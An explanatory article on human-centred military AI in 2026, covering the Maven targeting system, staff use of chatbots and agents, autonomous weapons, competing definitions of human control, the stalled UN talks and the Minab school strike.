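# Human-centred military AI and the changing role of people in human-machine teams

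## How AI is used in military work and whom it affects

Human-centred military AI is an approach to artificial intelligence in the armed forces that starts from the people who work with the systems, those who answer for what the systems help to do, and those who suffer the consequences. AI programs now find vehicles and buildings in satellite pictures, suggest which aircraft should attack them, draft reports and steer drones. Governments usually respond to worries about these uses by saying that people remain in charge. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign against Iran in 2026, said, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) pairs that statement with a warning that what AI systems can do is a separate matter from the rules for how people use them.

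Three kinds of system come up throughout the debate. Decision-support systems collect or rank information or recommend actions, but leave the formal decision to a person. They mainly change the work of intelligence analysts and the commanders who act on the results. Chatbots and AI agents write, summarise and plan, which is the daily work of staff officers. Uncrewed vehicles and autonomous weapons move and sometimes fight without a person aboard, which changes the job of the operator, the person who works directly with the machine during an operation. These categories overlap. An analyst who uses a decision-support system during a battle is also its operator, and some decision-support systems now contain AI agents.

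### Command, control and the staff

Command and control mean different things, though soldiers tend to use the terms together. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) takes the distinction from Australian Defence Force doctrine, in which command has five elements. A commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, makes decisions, and leads. Control is narrower than command. It is authority over part of what another organisation does, so that it carries out orders. For example, a commander might control the timing of another unit's artillery fire without commanding that unit.

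The doctrine helps in thinking about AI because software can do some of the deciding, while the things a commander has come with a position that a person holds. A machine that picks the best route has taken over a piece of decision-making. It has not become accountable for the convoy. (Outside doctrine, "control" also means a person's power to steer or stop a machine, and that is the sense in most arguments about weapons.)

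Nobody who commands a large force can gather all the information, weigh all the options and write all the orders alone. The staff does this: officers and specialists in intelligence, operations, supply, law and other fields, who prepare decisions for the commander and turn them into orders. Staffs can be very big. During the US invasion of Iraq in 2003, the cell that dealt with urgent targets drew on more than two thousand people, according to an assessment that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, cites in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

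### From detecting a target to striking it

A strike usually begins with a detection, when something in the sensor data looks like a missile launcher or a radar. An analyst checks what it is. Staff officers then work out whether their forces may lawfully attack it, how much it matters, and which unit and weapon could reach it. They draw up a course of action, including the direction of attack and the munition. A commander, or an officer with the commander's authority, approves and orders the strike. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage, and their findings shape the next list of targets.

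Most of the labour used to go into the early steps. In 2022, the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its pictures, CSIS reports. The pictures were also in different systems from the radar tracks and intercepted signals. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the Pentagon's effort to fix this, said his people had spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

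The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage with AI. Google worked on the project but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took Google's place and built what is now the Maven Smart System, a shared digital map that shows satellite and drone pictures, radar, electronic signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding 179 data sources into its version in 2024, and CSIS says the number has since grown considerably.

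Maven now covers every step from detection to damage assessment. A computer-vision model finds a possible target in live video and draws a yellow box around it. An analyst then confirms or rejects the label. With a few clicks, the user turns the detection into a target, and the software lists the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, ranked by factors such as time, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Klare (2026) adds in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that users can sort targets by type and strategic importance, and that the system can read damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes.

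AI changes each person's job differently. The analyst spends less time searching and more time accepting or rejecting what the software found. The staff officer receives a ranked list of weapons instead of compiling one. The commander gets more options, and gets them sooner, but has to judge them without having seen the work behind them, much of which software did.

Language models were added later. They let users ask the system questions in ordinary English, and they look for patterns across thousands of detections. The first was Anthropic's Claude. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its contractual limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon responded by requiring its suppliers to remove Claude from their military products. In May the Pentagon announced that eight other companies would supply AI for its secret and top secret networks, though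 DefenseScoop (2026) could not establish whether all eight were cleared to run there. An operator who has learned how one model behaves may therefore find that another has replaced it, even though the interface looks the same.

### How much difference Maven makes

The best-known measure comes from exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. Using Maven, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the 2,000-person cell used in the Iraq war. The result is impressive, but it compares an exercise with a war and measures output without showing how often each cell was right. An anonymous official's estimate that language models make targeting another five times faster is even weaker evidence.

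The numbers were larger in the Iran war, where US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. That is about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. Many people share the reviewing, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on a particular target, and the public record does not show how many of the targets Maven produced. The pace does explain why critics ask how closely anyone checked the targets, and why the bombing of a school in Minab raised questions about AI, even though it remains unclear whether AI had any part in it.

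Maven had about 20,000 users in May 2025 and about 50,000 in January 2026. By September 2026 it had more than 100,000, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). All the US combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in a region or a field such as transport, use it. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Defense One, 2026) describes its spread beyond targeting into logistics, force readiness, supply chains and budgets. NATO has its own version, and Poland signed a contract for Maven in November 2026, according to *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026).

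On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of September. That status gives a system its own line in the defence budget and a place in the five-year spending plan, and is about as permanent as a Pentagon programme can become. In late September Harper still described the change as an instruction with a deadline. The status also affects users. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University and former naval officer, told DefenseScoop (*Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*, 2026) that the armed services take on training and maintenance only once a system has this status. People had therefore been using Maven in war without formal training.

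In the same article, a former senior official said that a system that shows commanders the situation is fundamentally different from one through which they command, and that the new status could move Maven from the first towards the second. Hepworth and colleagues draw a similar line between AI that only describes and AI that recommends, though they concede that a description also influences its reader. Maven already describes and recommends, and users can order a strike from the screen that shows them the recommendation. The line is therefore hard to find in the software and has to lie in what people do before they order a strike.

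### Chatbots and agents in staff work

Many people in the US forces use AI through GenAI.mil, a web portal that the Pentagon opened in December 2025. It gives service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial chatbots for office work and similar tasks. At first it offered Google's Gemini, and in August 2026 it added ChatGPT and Grok. It had 1.5 million users after six months. By September, about 1.7 million of the department's 3 million people had used it, and some 500,000 appeared to use it nearly every day, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported an official's higher figure. The portal cannot have had more users in one week than in total, so either the smaller number was out of date or the two officials were counting different things.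 Neither number shows what people do with the tool or how well they check its answers.

An AI agent is a model with tools, memory and a goal. Unlike a chatbot, which answers questions, it carries out a task in many steps. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, describes the usual design, in which software around the model lets it plan, act and look at the result before planning again. Pentagon staff had built about 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil by April 2026. Most of these presumably help with paperwork, but some plans are more ambitious. Army Cyber Command has "mapped out" a whole network defence team made up of agents, including network analysts, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). Agents are also moving towards targeting. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reported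 in June on one such tool and on continuing concerns about how much power agents should have and who governs them.

Using an AI agent to draft documents changes a staff officer's role as well as speeding up the writing. Drafting an estimate of the enemy or comparing three plans also helps officers understand a situation well enough to brief the commander. If an agent does the drafting, the officer becomes its editor and has to find another way to know what the document leaves out.

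### Uncrewed vehicles and autonomous weapons

An uncrewed vehicle is not necessarily autonomous. Hepworth and colleagues write that most military robots still work by remote control. Autonomy comes in degrees. For example, a drone may fly its own route while an operator makes every decision about using force.

An autonomous weapon can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on, with nothing more for an operator to do. This definition follows a 2023 Pentagon directive and is the most widely cited, although no definition has universal agreement. Hepworth and colleagues think it would be hard to name a fully autonomous weapon that any force has fielded successfully. That judgement depends on what "fully" means, because a weapon that searches for one kind of target, in one area, for a few minutes meets the directive's definition even though a person has chosen the area,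 the time and the kind of target.

Operators of such machines spend less time steering and more time monitoring, often watching several at once, and commanders have to decide in advance what the machines may do when the radio link fails. The United States is now building an organisation around these machines. In autumn 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for defining it more fully (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

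### The "AI-first" strategy

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth issued a strategy to turn the US military into an "AI-first" force, in a memorandum to senior leaders and combatant commanders (Department of War, 2026). The strategy centres on seven "Pace-Setting Projects", along with orders to open up data across the department and more computing power, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* also describes a 30-day "AI Model Parity" requirement, meant to keep the department's models current.

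Hegseth's definition of "AI-first" matters to the people in these jobs because it requires the forces to reimagine their processes and tactics, rather than just add AI to existing work. He wrote this in a passage reproduced by AFCEA, a professional association for military communications and electronics. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, made a similar argument in September. Commanders who once waited hours for new satellite pictures now get them in minutes with possible targets already marked, and Stanley concluded that they also have to change how they make decisions.

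Oversight has moved more slowly. The Pentagon gave one office the job of overseeing responsible use of AI in 2022, and by February 2026 that office had filled three of its ten authorised posts, Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, citing an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress. The vacancies do not prove that anyone is using AI badly, since commanders, lawyers and testers elsewhere also influence how it is used. The Pentagon has set out in some detail what it wants from the machines, but it has said far less about what the people working with them need to know, which parts of the work they should keep doing themselves, and what authority they must keep when machines do more of the rest.

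## What "human-centred" means for military AI

Almost everyone with a stake in military AI wants it to be human-centred. The Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy called for "human-centered" adoption, the UN General Assembly recognised the need for a human-centric approach in December 2024, and China calls for a "people-centered" one. They can agree so easily because they mean different things by the term, and a system can be human-centred in one sense but not in another. Some mean the people an attack may kill, and others mean the system's operators. The British government means everyone a system affects during its lifetime, and some researchers mean the people whose decisions software now helps to shape.

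### The people whom war affects

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which protects and assists victims of war under the Geneva Conventions, has argued for a human-centred approach since 2019. Its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, from April 2025, describes this approach as considering both the people whom military AI may affect and the duties of the people who use it or order its use.

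Under the law of war, whoever plans or decides on an attack has to judge whether the target is military, whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and what precautions could reduce that harm. The ICRC argued in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* (2019) that combatants cannot transfer this responsibility to a machine. A program may estimate how many people are in a building, but an officer still has to decide whether the expected civilian deaths would be excessive.

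The ICRC does not oppose the technology. Some armed forces already use software to estimate civilian casualties, and the ICRC suggests further tools that could track where civilians are or recognise protected emblems. But it worries that an officer could become a "human rubber stamp" by attacking solely because of a program's output. It therefore wants interfaces that let users challenge a result, tests that include realistic civilian behaviour, and checks against all other reasonably available sources. It also recommends "tactical patience", which can mean deliberately slowing down at certain points to leave time for thought. It says users should first ask whether they ought to use such a tool for the task at all.

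The two parts could conflict. If software one day judged targets more accurately than officers do, concern for the people under attack would seem to favour the software. The ICRC's legal answer is that only people can comply with the law and be held accountable for breaking it. Its ethical answer is that human agency in decisions to use force preserves moral responsibility and human dignity. The legal answer is strong under current law, but the ethical one will persuade only those who think it matters who decides, even when the outcome is the same.

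### The people at the screen

Engineers usually use "human-centred" in a narrower sense, to describe design that starts from what users need to do and involves them in building and testing the system. Human-systems integration extends this idea to the organisation, so that planners treat the number of people and their skills, workload and training as part of the design.

The UK Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), makes human-centred design compulsory. Project teams must identify the users, work out their needs, and involve them in testing, including after developers retrain the AI. They must also analyse which functions to give to people and which to the machine.

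In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish list six things from NATO research that good design gives a user: freedom to choose between courses of action, the means to change what the system does, enough time, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system, and the ability to predict its behaviour. Users can have each of these to a different degree. An operator might have plenty of time but little idea why the software ranked one target above another.

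The ministry expects human-centred design to improve performance, cut risk and cost, and make people more willing to adopt new systems. Those are good reasons for an armed force to want it, but they concern how well a system does its job and have little bearing on whether the job is worth doing. A footnote in JSP 936 would widen the idea by counting everyone who comes into contact with a system, or is affected by it, as a "user". Taken literally, this would involve people in a target area in designing and testing the weapon, which is hard to imagine. The nearest substitute is probably the simulated civilians that the ICRC wants in tests.

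### Everyone the system touches

"Human-centricity" is the first of five ethical principles for AI that the British Ministry of Defence published in 2022, and JSP 936 turns it into a procedure. A team must identify everyone who interacts with a system or is affected by it, including "targets of military action". It then assesses the effects on each group in every mode of operation, including physical injury and effects on political freedom, livelihoods, culture, health, food, the environment and access to information. Effects should be as positive as possible, and the benefits must outweigh any harm. Dstl, the ministry's research laboratory, helped to make a training card called *What does Human Centricity mean in the context of AI development*. The card describes the principle as effectively a cost-benefit analysis and applies it to adversaries as well, while taking account of military necessity.

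When assessing how a weapon affects the wellbeing of its target, the ministry separates harmful effects from "intended military effects". Killing enemy soldiers in a lawful attack counts as an intended effect, although the team still has to show that the benefit of using AI outweighs its wider negative impacts. No weapon could pass the test without some such distinction, but it makes the result depend heavily on what the ministry intends, and the ministry does the weighing itself.

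The ministry has some internal checks. The projects with the gravest ethical risks go to the second permanent under-secretary, one of its most senior officials, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Staff must halt a system that is causing severe harm until they can manage the risk. But JSP 936 accepts that ethical risks may require trade-offs with operational effectiveness, as long as a designated senior officer identifies and manages them. When the ministry issued the directive in November 2024, it described the document as in many ways an "ideal end state", because many supporting tools were still in development.

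### The people whose decisions change

In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) argues that people and machines now shape military decisions together. She calls this distributed agency, where agency is the ability to make choices and act. On her account, agency arises from the way people and software work together rather than belonging to either alone, and some ways of working leave more room for human choice than others.

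An officer might approve 20 strikes a day both before and after a targeting tool is introduced, even though the tool changes how targets are chosen. Before, the officer's colleagues chose which reports to read and which buildings to examine. Now software selects and ranks the buildings, and the officer mostly considers those near the top. Bode lists pressures that increase this reliance on software, including lack of time, the volume of data and people's tendency to defer to automated systems. A headquarters also has many tools that pass their outputs to one another, so the reliance can grow without anyone deciding that it should.

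Bode therefore criticises how Western armed forces talk about human-systems integration. They tend to list what people and machines each do best, then divide the work accordingly. She argues that handing a task to a machine also creates new weaknesses, such as the well-documented difficulty people have staying alert while monitoring automation. She also warns of the "moral crumple zone", in which people take the blame for decisions they had little power over.

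Bode wants armed forces to map how much room each practice leaves for human choice and then decide which changes they can accept. Machine influence may be less of a problem in processing data than in nominating targets. She offers a spectrum but gives no way to measure where a practice falls on it. Her practical point holds even for readers who doubt that software has agency in any sense, because a ranked list still influences the officer who uses it.

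### An attempt to combine them

*Responsible by Design* (2025), by the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), draws on all of these concerns. The Dutch foreign ministry launched the commission in 2023. Its 18 members include computer scientists and lawyers, and Bode was one of its expert advisers.

The commission's central idea is "responsibility by design". Developers should build in legal and ethical compliance from the start, and armed forces should maintain it throughout a system's life and in their own organisations. Three principles follow from this idea. Military AI must comply with international law. Its makers must develop and test it in a structured way that protects human agency and accountability. Institutions must support the people who develop and use it, including through continuous training, so that they can make informed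 decisions. The most concrete of the commission's five recommendations is a legally binding agreement to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. The others cover law and ethics, national policies on human responsibility, a permanent international dialogue and a network of experts.

Part of the second principle is in tension with Bode's warning. The commission wants engineers to ensure that "ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions remains with human operators", but giving an operator a button marked "approve" is enough to leave them responsible. The third principle is therefore essential, because it also places duties on the institution. States are not obliged to follow the commission's recommendations. In the document from the 2026 summit on responsible military AI, published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the participants "take note" of the commission's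 report, which in diplomatic language falls short of endorsing it.

### What China's wording commits it to

*Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), a submission to the UN by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, sets out a "people-centered approach" in which people are always the "final subject of responsibility", weapon systems must be under human control, and military AI should respect human dignity and human rights. In a working paper for a UN arms-control meeting, China (2025) added that states should strive to minimise collateral casualties. Shen Jian, its disarmament ambassador, said in June 2026 that "all relevant weapon systems" should remain under human control at all times, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). In September Fu Cong, its ambassador to the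 UN, told the Security Council that humans must always have the power to make the final decision, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). Admiral Cooper promised nearly the same thing about American strikes on Iran.

These statements add little that anyone could enforce. China framed the submission as suggestions to all countries, and none creates a new legal obligation, although the law of war still binds China. The wording requires a responsible person and some human control over weapons, but it does not specify how much time or understanding that person needs, or which weapons are "relevant". Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, found that China supports a ban on lethal autonomous weapons but defines them narrowly.

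China's human-centred wording may still be sincere. Chinese military publications consistently argue that final decisions must stay with human commanders, according to an article from the Royal Australian Air Force. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026), in *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, examined the debate inside China and found that human control there means control led by the Communist Party. A party that wants to keep command of its army has its own reasons to stop machines from making decisions. The ICRC's *A humanitarian perspective on military AI* welcomed China's emphasis on people, and in it an ICRC official saw connections between the Chinese and Red Cross approaches. The two approaches overlap, but the ICRC bases human control on the legal and ethical duties of whoever carries out an attack, while Party control rests on political authority.

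### A tool that triples the number of strikes

Suppose a headquarters adopts a targeting tool. The staff officers like it, their workload halves, and the number of strikes triples, with a person approving each one.

If the officers used to spend 60 hours a day on ten strikes, they had six hours for each. They now spend 30 hours on 30 strikes, or one hour each. This does not prove that they think less about each strike. If analysis took up only 3 percent of the time, as Drew Cukor estimated for work before Maven, the original six hours included about 11 minutes of analysis, and an hour with the tool might include more. So neither the lighter workload nor the officers' satisfaction shows whether their judgement got better or worse.

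The tool looks like a success by the standards of human-centred design. A careful designer would still test whether the officers catch its mistakes, because people can be comfortable with a tool that misleads them. But the designer would have no particular reason to object to the extra strikes, which the customer wanted.

The ICRC would object to accepting the tool on this evidence. Increasing the number of strikes from ten to 30 is not itself unlawful if each strike is lawful, but total harm to nearby civilians rises unless the average harm per strike falls by at least two-thirds. The growing pace and scale of war is one of the concerns in the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI. The ICRC would also want to know how the officers used their hour, and whether they checked the tool against other sources.

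Under JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence would need an assessment of the effects on civilians as well as on the staff before deciding. It could then decide either way. The extra strikes on enemy forces would count as an intended military effect, and officials might conclude that the benefits outweighed the harm to civilians.

Bode's account raises the question of why the number tripled. The officers may always have known of 30 good targets but had time for only ten, in which case the tool helped them do what they already wanted. Or the tool may have made weaker targets look worth attacking, and so changed the headquarters' policy without an order from anyone. The staff could find out by working up a sample of the targets without the tool and counting how many they would still choose. China's public wording gives less reason to look into it, because a person made the final decision under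 either explanation.

### The case for putting technology first

One could argue that this approach puts the wrong thing at the centre, because the people best protected in a war are those whose side wins quickly. Long wars kill more soldiers and civilians and leave more people without hospitals or food. An army that destroys enemy missile launchers before they fire protects its own cities, and a strong enough army may deter the attack altogether. If one side slows down to follow careful procedures and the other does not, the slower side's own people suffer. On this view, armed forces should adopt the best technology as fast as they can and change people's jobs to suit it.

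This argument is serious, and it is also about saving human lives. The British ministry's directive contains its ethical rules and also gives saving lives and keeping a military edge as reasons to adopt AI. The argument is most convincing for defence against incoming missiles, where a delay of seconds can kill people and an interception may endanger few civilians.

This argument is weaker for attacks in places where civilians live. The civilian harm that one side's strikes cause is the number of strikes per day, times the average harm per strike, times the number of days. If the number of strikes per day triples and the harm per strike stays the same, total harm falls only if the war ends in less than a third of the time. If the harm per strike also halves, the war has to end in less than two-thirds of the time. Either might happen, and a shorter war would also prevent harm that the enemy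 would have done. But supporters of the tool have to show that it shortens the war, and they can't do that by counting strikes.

The enemy may acquire similar tools, in which case neither side wins quickly. The ICRC warns that faster operations increase the risk of miscalculation and escalation. Even a quick victory mainly protects the winners, whereas the law of war also protects civilians on the losing side. The ICRC noted in 2019 that precision technologies "are not beneficial in themselves", because results depend on how people use them.

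Preventing mistakes serves both aims, since strikes on the wrong targets waste weapons and time. The British ministry argues that responsible development produces more reliable and effective systems. But the aims still conflict when an officer pauses over a target that turns out to be correct. The pause loses time, and a human-centred force has to accept some of these delays.

### What an armed force would have to do

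Someone's approval before each strike is not enough to meet all of these concerns. An armed force would also have to meet several practical requirements:

- The person who approves an attack has the time, information and authority to refuse it.
- The force divides work between people and machines according to how well they perform together in realistic tests, and does not assume that each will keep its usual strengths.
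- Operators know enough about their tools, and have practised enough with them, to recognise when the output is likely to be wrong.
- Nobody supervises more machines than one person can attend to.
- A commander answers for what the machines do and has the power to limit or stop them, with a staff that can still question the software's work.
- The force records what happens to civilians as well as to its own people, and suspends a tool when the results show that it is unreliable or unsafe.

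## Human control and judgement, and when an approval counts

Officials who promise that people will stay in control of military AI usually mean that somebody will approve each attack. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 said that human approval may not be enough (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An officer who studies a target for an hour before approving it and one who approves it after ten seconds both count as a "human in the loop".

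### In, on and out of the loop

The loop is the cycle in which a system senses something, decides what to do and acts. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person to approve each attack. With a human on the loop, it attacks unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, it attacks without approval, and nobody can stop it in time.

The difference between being in the loop and on the loop appears when the person hesitates. Suppose a ship's radar picks up what may be a missile 40 seconds away, and the officer on watch can't tell whether it is real. If the officer does nothing, the ship's guns fire when the officer is on the loop but not when the officer is in the loop. Whoever chooses between the two positions is choosing whether to risk firing at something that isn't a missile or failing to stop a real one when the officer has no time to think.

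The main US rule on such weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, classifies them in a similar way. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only targets an operator has selected, and autonomous if it selects its own targets, even if an operator watches it and can halt it. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person in the loop.

Governments agree most readily on human control of nuclear weapons. In 2024 the United States and China jointly stated that AI should not have the authority to launch them. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, suggests that people who want a human in this loop are thinking of someone like Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer warning of an American missile launch to be false and did not pass it on. The joint statement covers only the decision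 to launch, so it leaves both countries free to use AI in the warnings and intelligence reports a leader would base that decision on.

Such a report can be dangerous by itself. CNN reported in September 2026 that US forces had prepared to board a Chinese ship during the Iran war, believing it carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The belief came from an "entirely false" report by an analyst who had used AI. Military aircraft were already in the air when someone found the mistake, and one of CNN's sources thought the mistake had almost started a war.

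People made the decisions in this case too, but they were worse placed than Petrov. He expected a real attack to involve far more missiles than the handful on his screen, so he had reason to doubt the computer. The officers planning the boarding had a finished report. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to pass on how uncertain their sources are. She said AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from.

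### Three formulas

Because a person's place in the loop says so little about what that person can do, diplomats and lawyers have looked for better wording. The best-known phrase, "meaningful human control", arose from the fear that autonomous weapons would operate across wide areas for long periods with no human supervisor to turn to. It has no agreed definition. Drawing on papers by Ekelhof (2019) and Eklund (2020), Hepworth and colleagues list four conditions that the existing definitions have in common:

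- Operators have enough training and experience to make informed decisions, and the system gives them clear and reliable information.
- Operators can change what the system does, switch it off or stop it from attacking a particular target, and they have enough time to understand the situation first.
- The system behaves predictably and reliably, thanks to good design and extensive testing.
- People are accountable for the system throughout its life, from the first concept to its retirement.

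By this standard, an officer who approves every strike without reliable information lacks meaningful control. An officer who supervises a well-tested weapon and has time to stop it may have meaningful control, even though the weapon can strike without approval.

Hepworth and colleagues think the phrase sets too strict a requirement. They find it paradoxical to build machines that can act alone and then limit them so that a person can always step in, because doing so gives up the speed that made the machines attractive. An enemy can also jam the radio link the person needs. The researchers would rather have commanders set limits in advance and let the machine work within them.

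The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 says that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That wording doesn't mention control, and people can exercise judgement before a launch but have no way to intervene afterwards. For example, a commander might check that a stretch of sea holds only enemy warships, then launch a missile that searches for their radars for an hour and can't be called back. That could satisfy the directive, but it doesn't meet the demand for a way to intervene.

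The United States told the UN in 2018 that the "appropriate" level of judgement varies between weapons and situations. That is reasonable, but it leaves the Pentagon to decide what is appropriate for its own weapons. As a safeguard, the directive requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons before development and again before the forces receive them, with some exceptions.

Hepworth and colleagues report that the UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons, which works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, has moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The new phrase combines "judgement", the American term, with "control", the term preferred by supporters of a treaty on these weapons. It also keeps the flexibility of "appropriate". An officer defending a ship in an empty sea needs less time per target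 than one attacking a city. Any sensible rule has to allow for that difference, but the phrase sets no minimum for either officer.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The UN group's new mandate does not include negotiating a treaty. The convention's 128 member states met in Geneva in November 2026 and needed consensus, which gave each of them a veto. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the law of war already covers these weapons.

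The text grew weaker during the last night. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes a draft from about two in the morning that would have had states "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. The group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". Jurist reports that the ICRC regretted the result and again asked for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". Løvold concludes that states serious about such rules will have to pursue them elsewhere.

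Even a binding text might not settle much if it required only that human control suit the context. Each state would still judge its own weapons unless the text also set limits that outsiders could check, such as how long a weapon may search or what kinds of target it may attack.

The American directive, whose current wording dates from January 2023, is also changing. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline.

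The revision matters for decision-support systems because the directive's definitions depend on what a weapon does after someone activates it, and software such as Maven proposes targets before that point. CSIS argues for treating the whole chain of software from detection to strike as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours a smaller update. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth on 12 June to ask how the new version would guard against the risks of AI targeting recommendations, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Gallego (2026) also asked which staff the Pentagon had assigned to prevent civilian harm from these tools.

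Congress may write part of the directive into law. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The defence bill would require human judgement and make the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. But it does not specify what human judgement would involve, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

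### The school in Minab

The strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026 gives some idea of what these formulas would have to prevent. The school shared a walled compound with a Revolutionary Guard base. Iran had fenced the building off from the base and converted it into a school more than a decade earlier. On the first morning of the war, after hearing that Tehran was being bombed, the staff phoned parents to collect their children. Many children were still waiting when missiles hit at least five buildings in the compound, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*.

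Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, put the death toll between 157 and 168. It identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths. A UN mission also counted 157 and saw grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

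The United States had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an American analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached the commanders. Other people reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* takes this account from the Los Angeles Times and adds that the official database dates from the 1980s, still depends heavily on manual entries, and has an automated replacement that is years late.

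Reviewers had further chances to catch the mistake. According to former officials cited in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), the compound would have been a "deliberate" target, a type that planners choose in advance. Military lawyers scrutinise the list of such targets, and reviewers check each one again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. New walls and a separate entrance were visible in satellite images, but only to someone who compared recent pictures with older ones. The US process also has an optional step called target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target. It remains unclear whether anyone used it for the school.

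The Pentagon had also cut the staff who worked on this problem. Hegseth shrank the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the Pentagon had set up in 2022 at Congress's direction. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, told the Associated Press that the cuts ended its work on updating the "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. He said it was well known that the list was out of date. Looking for places like this school was part of the office's job, though a larger office might still have missed it.

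### Whether people or AI made the mistake

The reports disagree about how much AI had to do with the strike. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who collect intelligence and build target lists. They said the forces used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas this target was fixed and already on file. On this account, AI might have prevented the strike, because an internet search would have turned up the school.

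Later reports gave AI a larger role. Bloomberg reported, according to EconoTimes, that Maven had recommended the site as a target. By late November, several reports had blamed over-reliance on AI as well as outdated intelligence and ignored warnings, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

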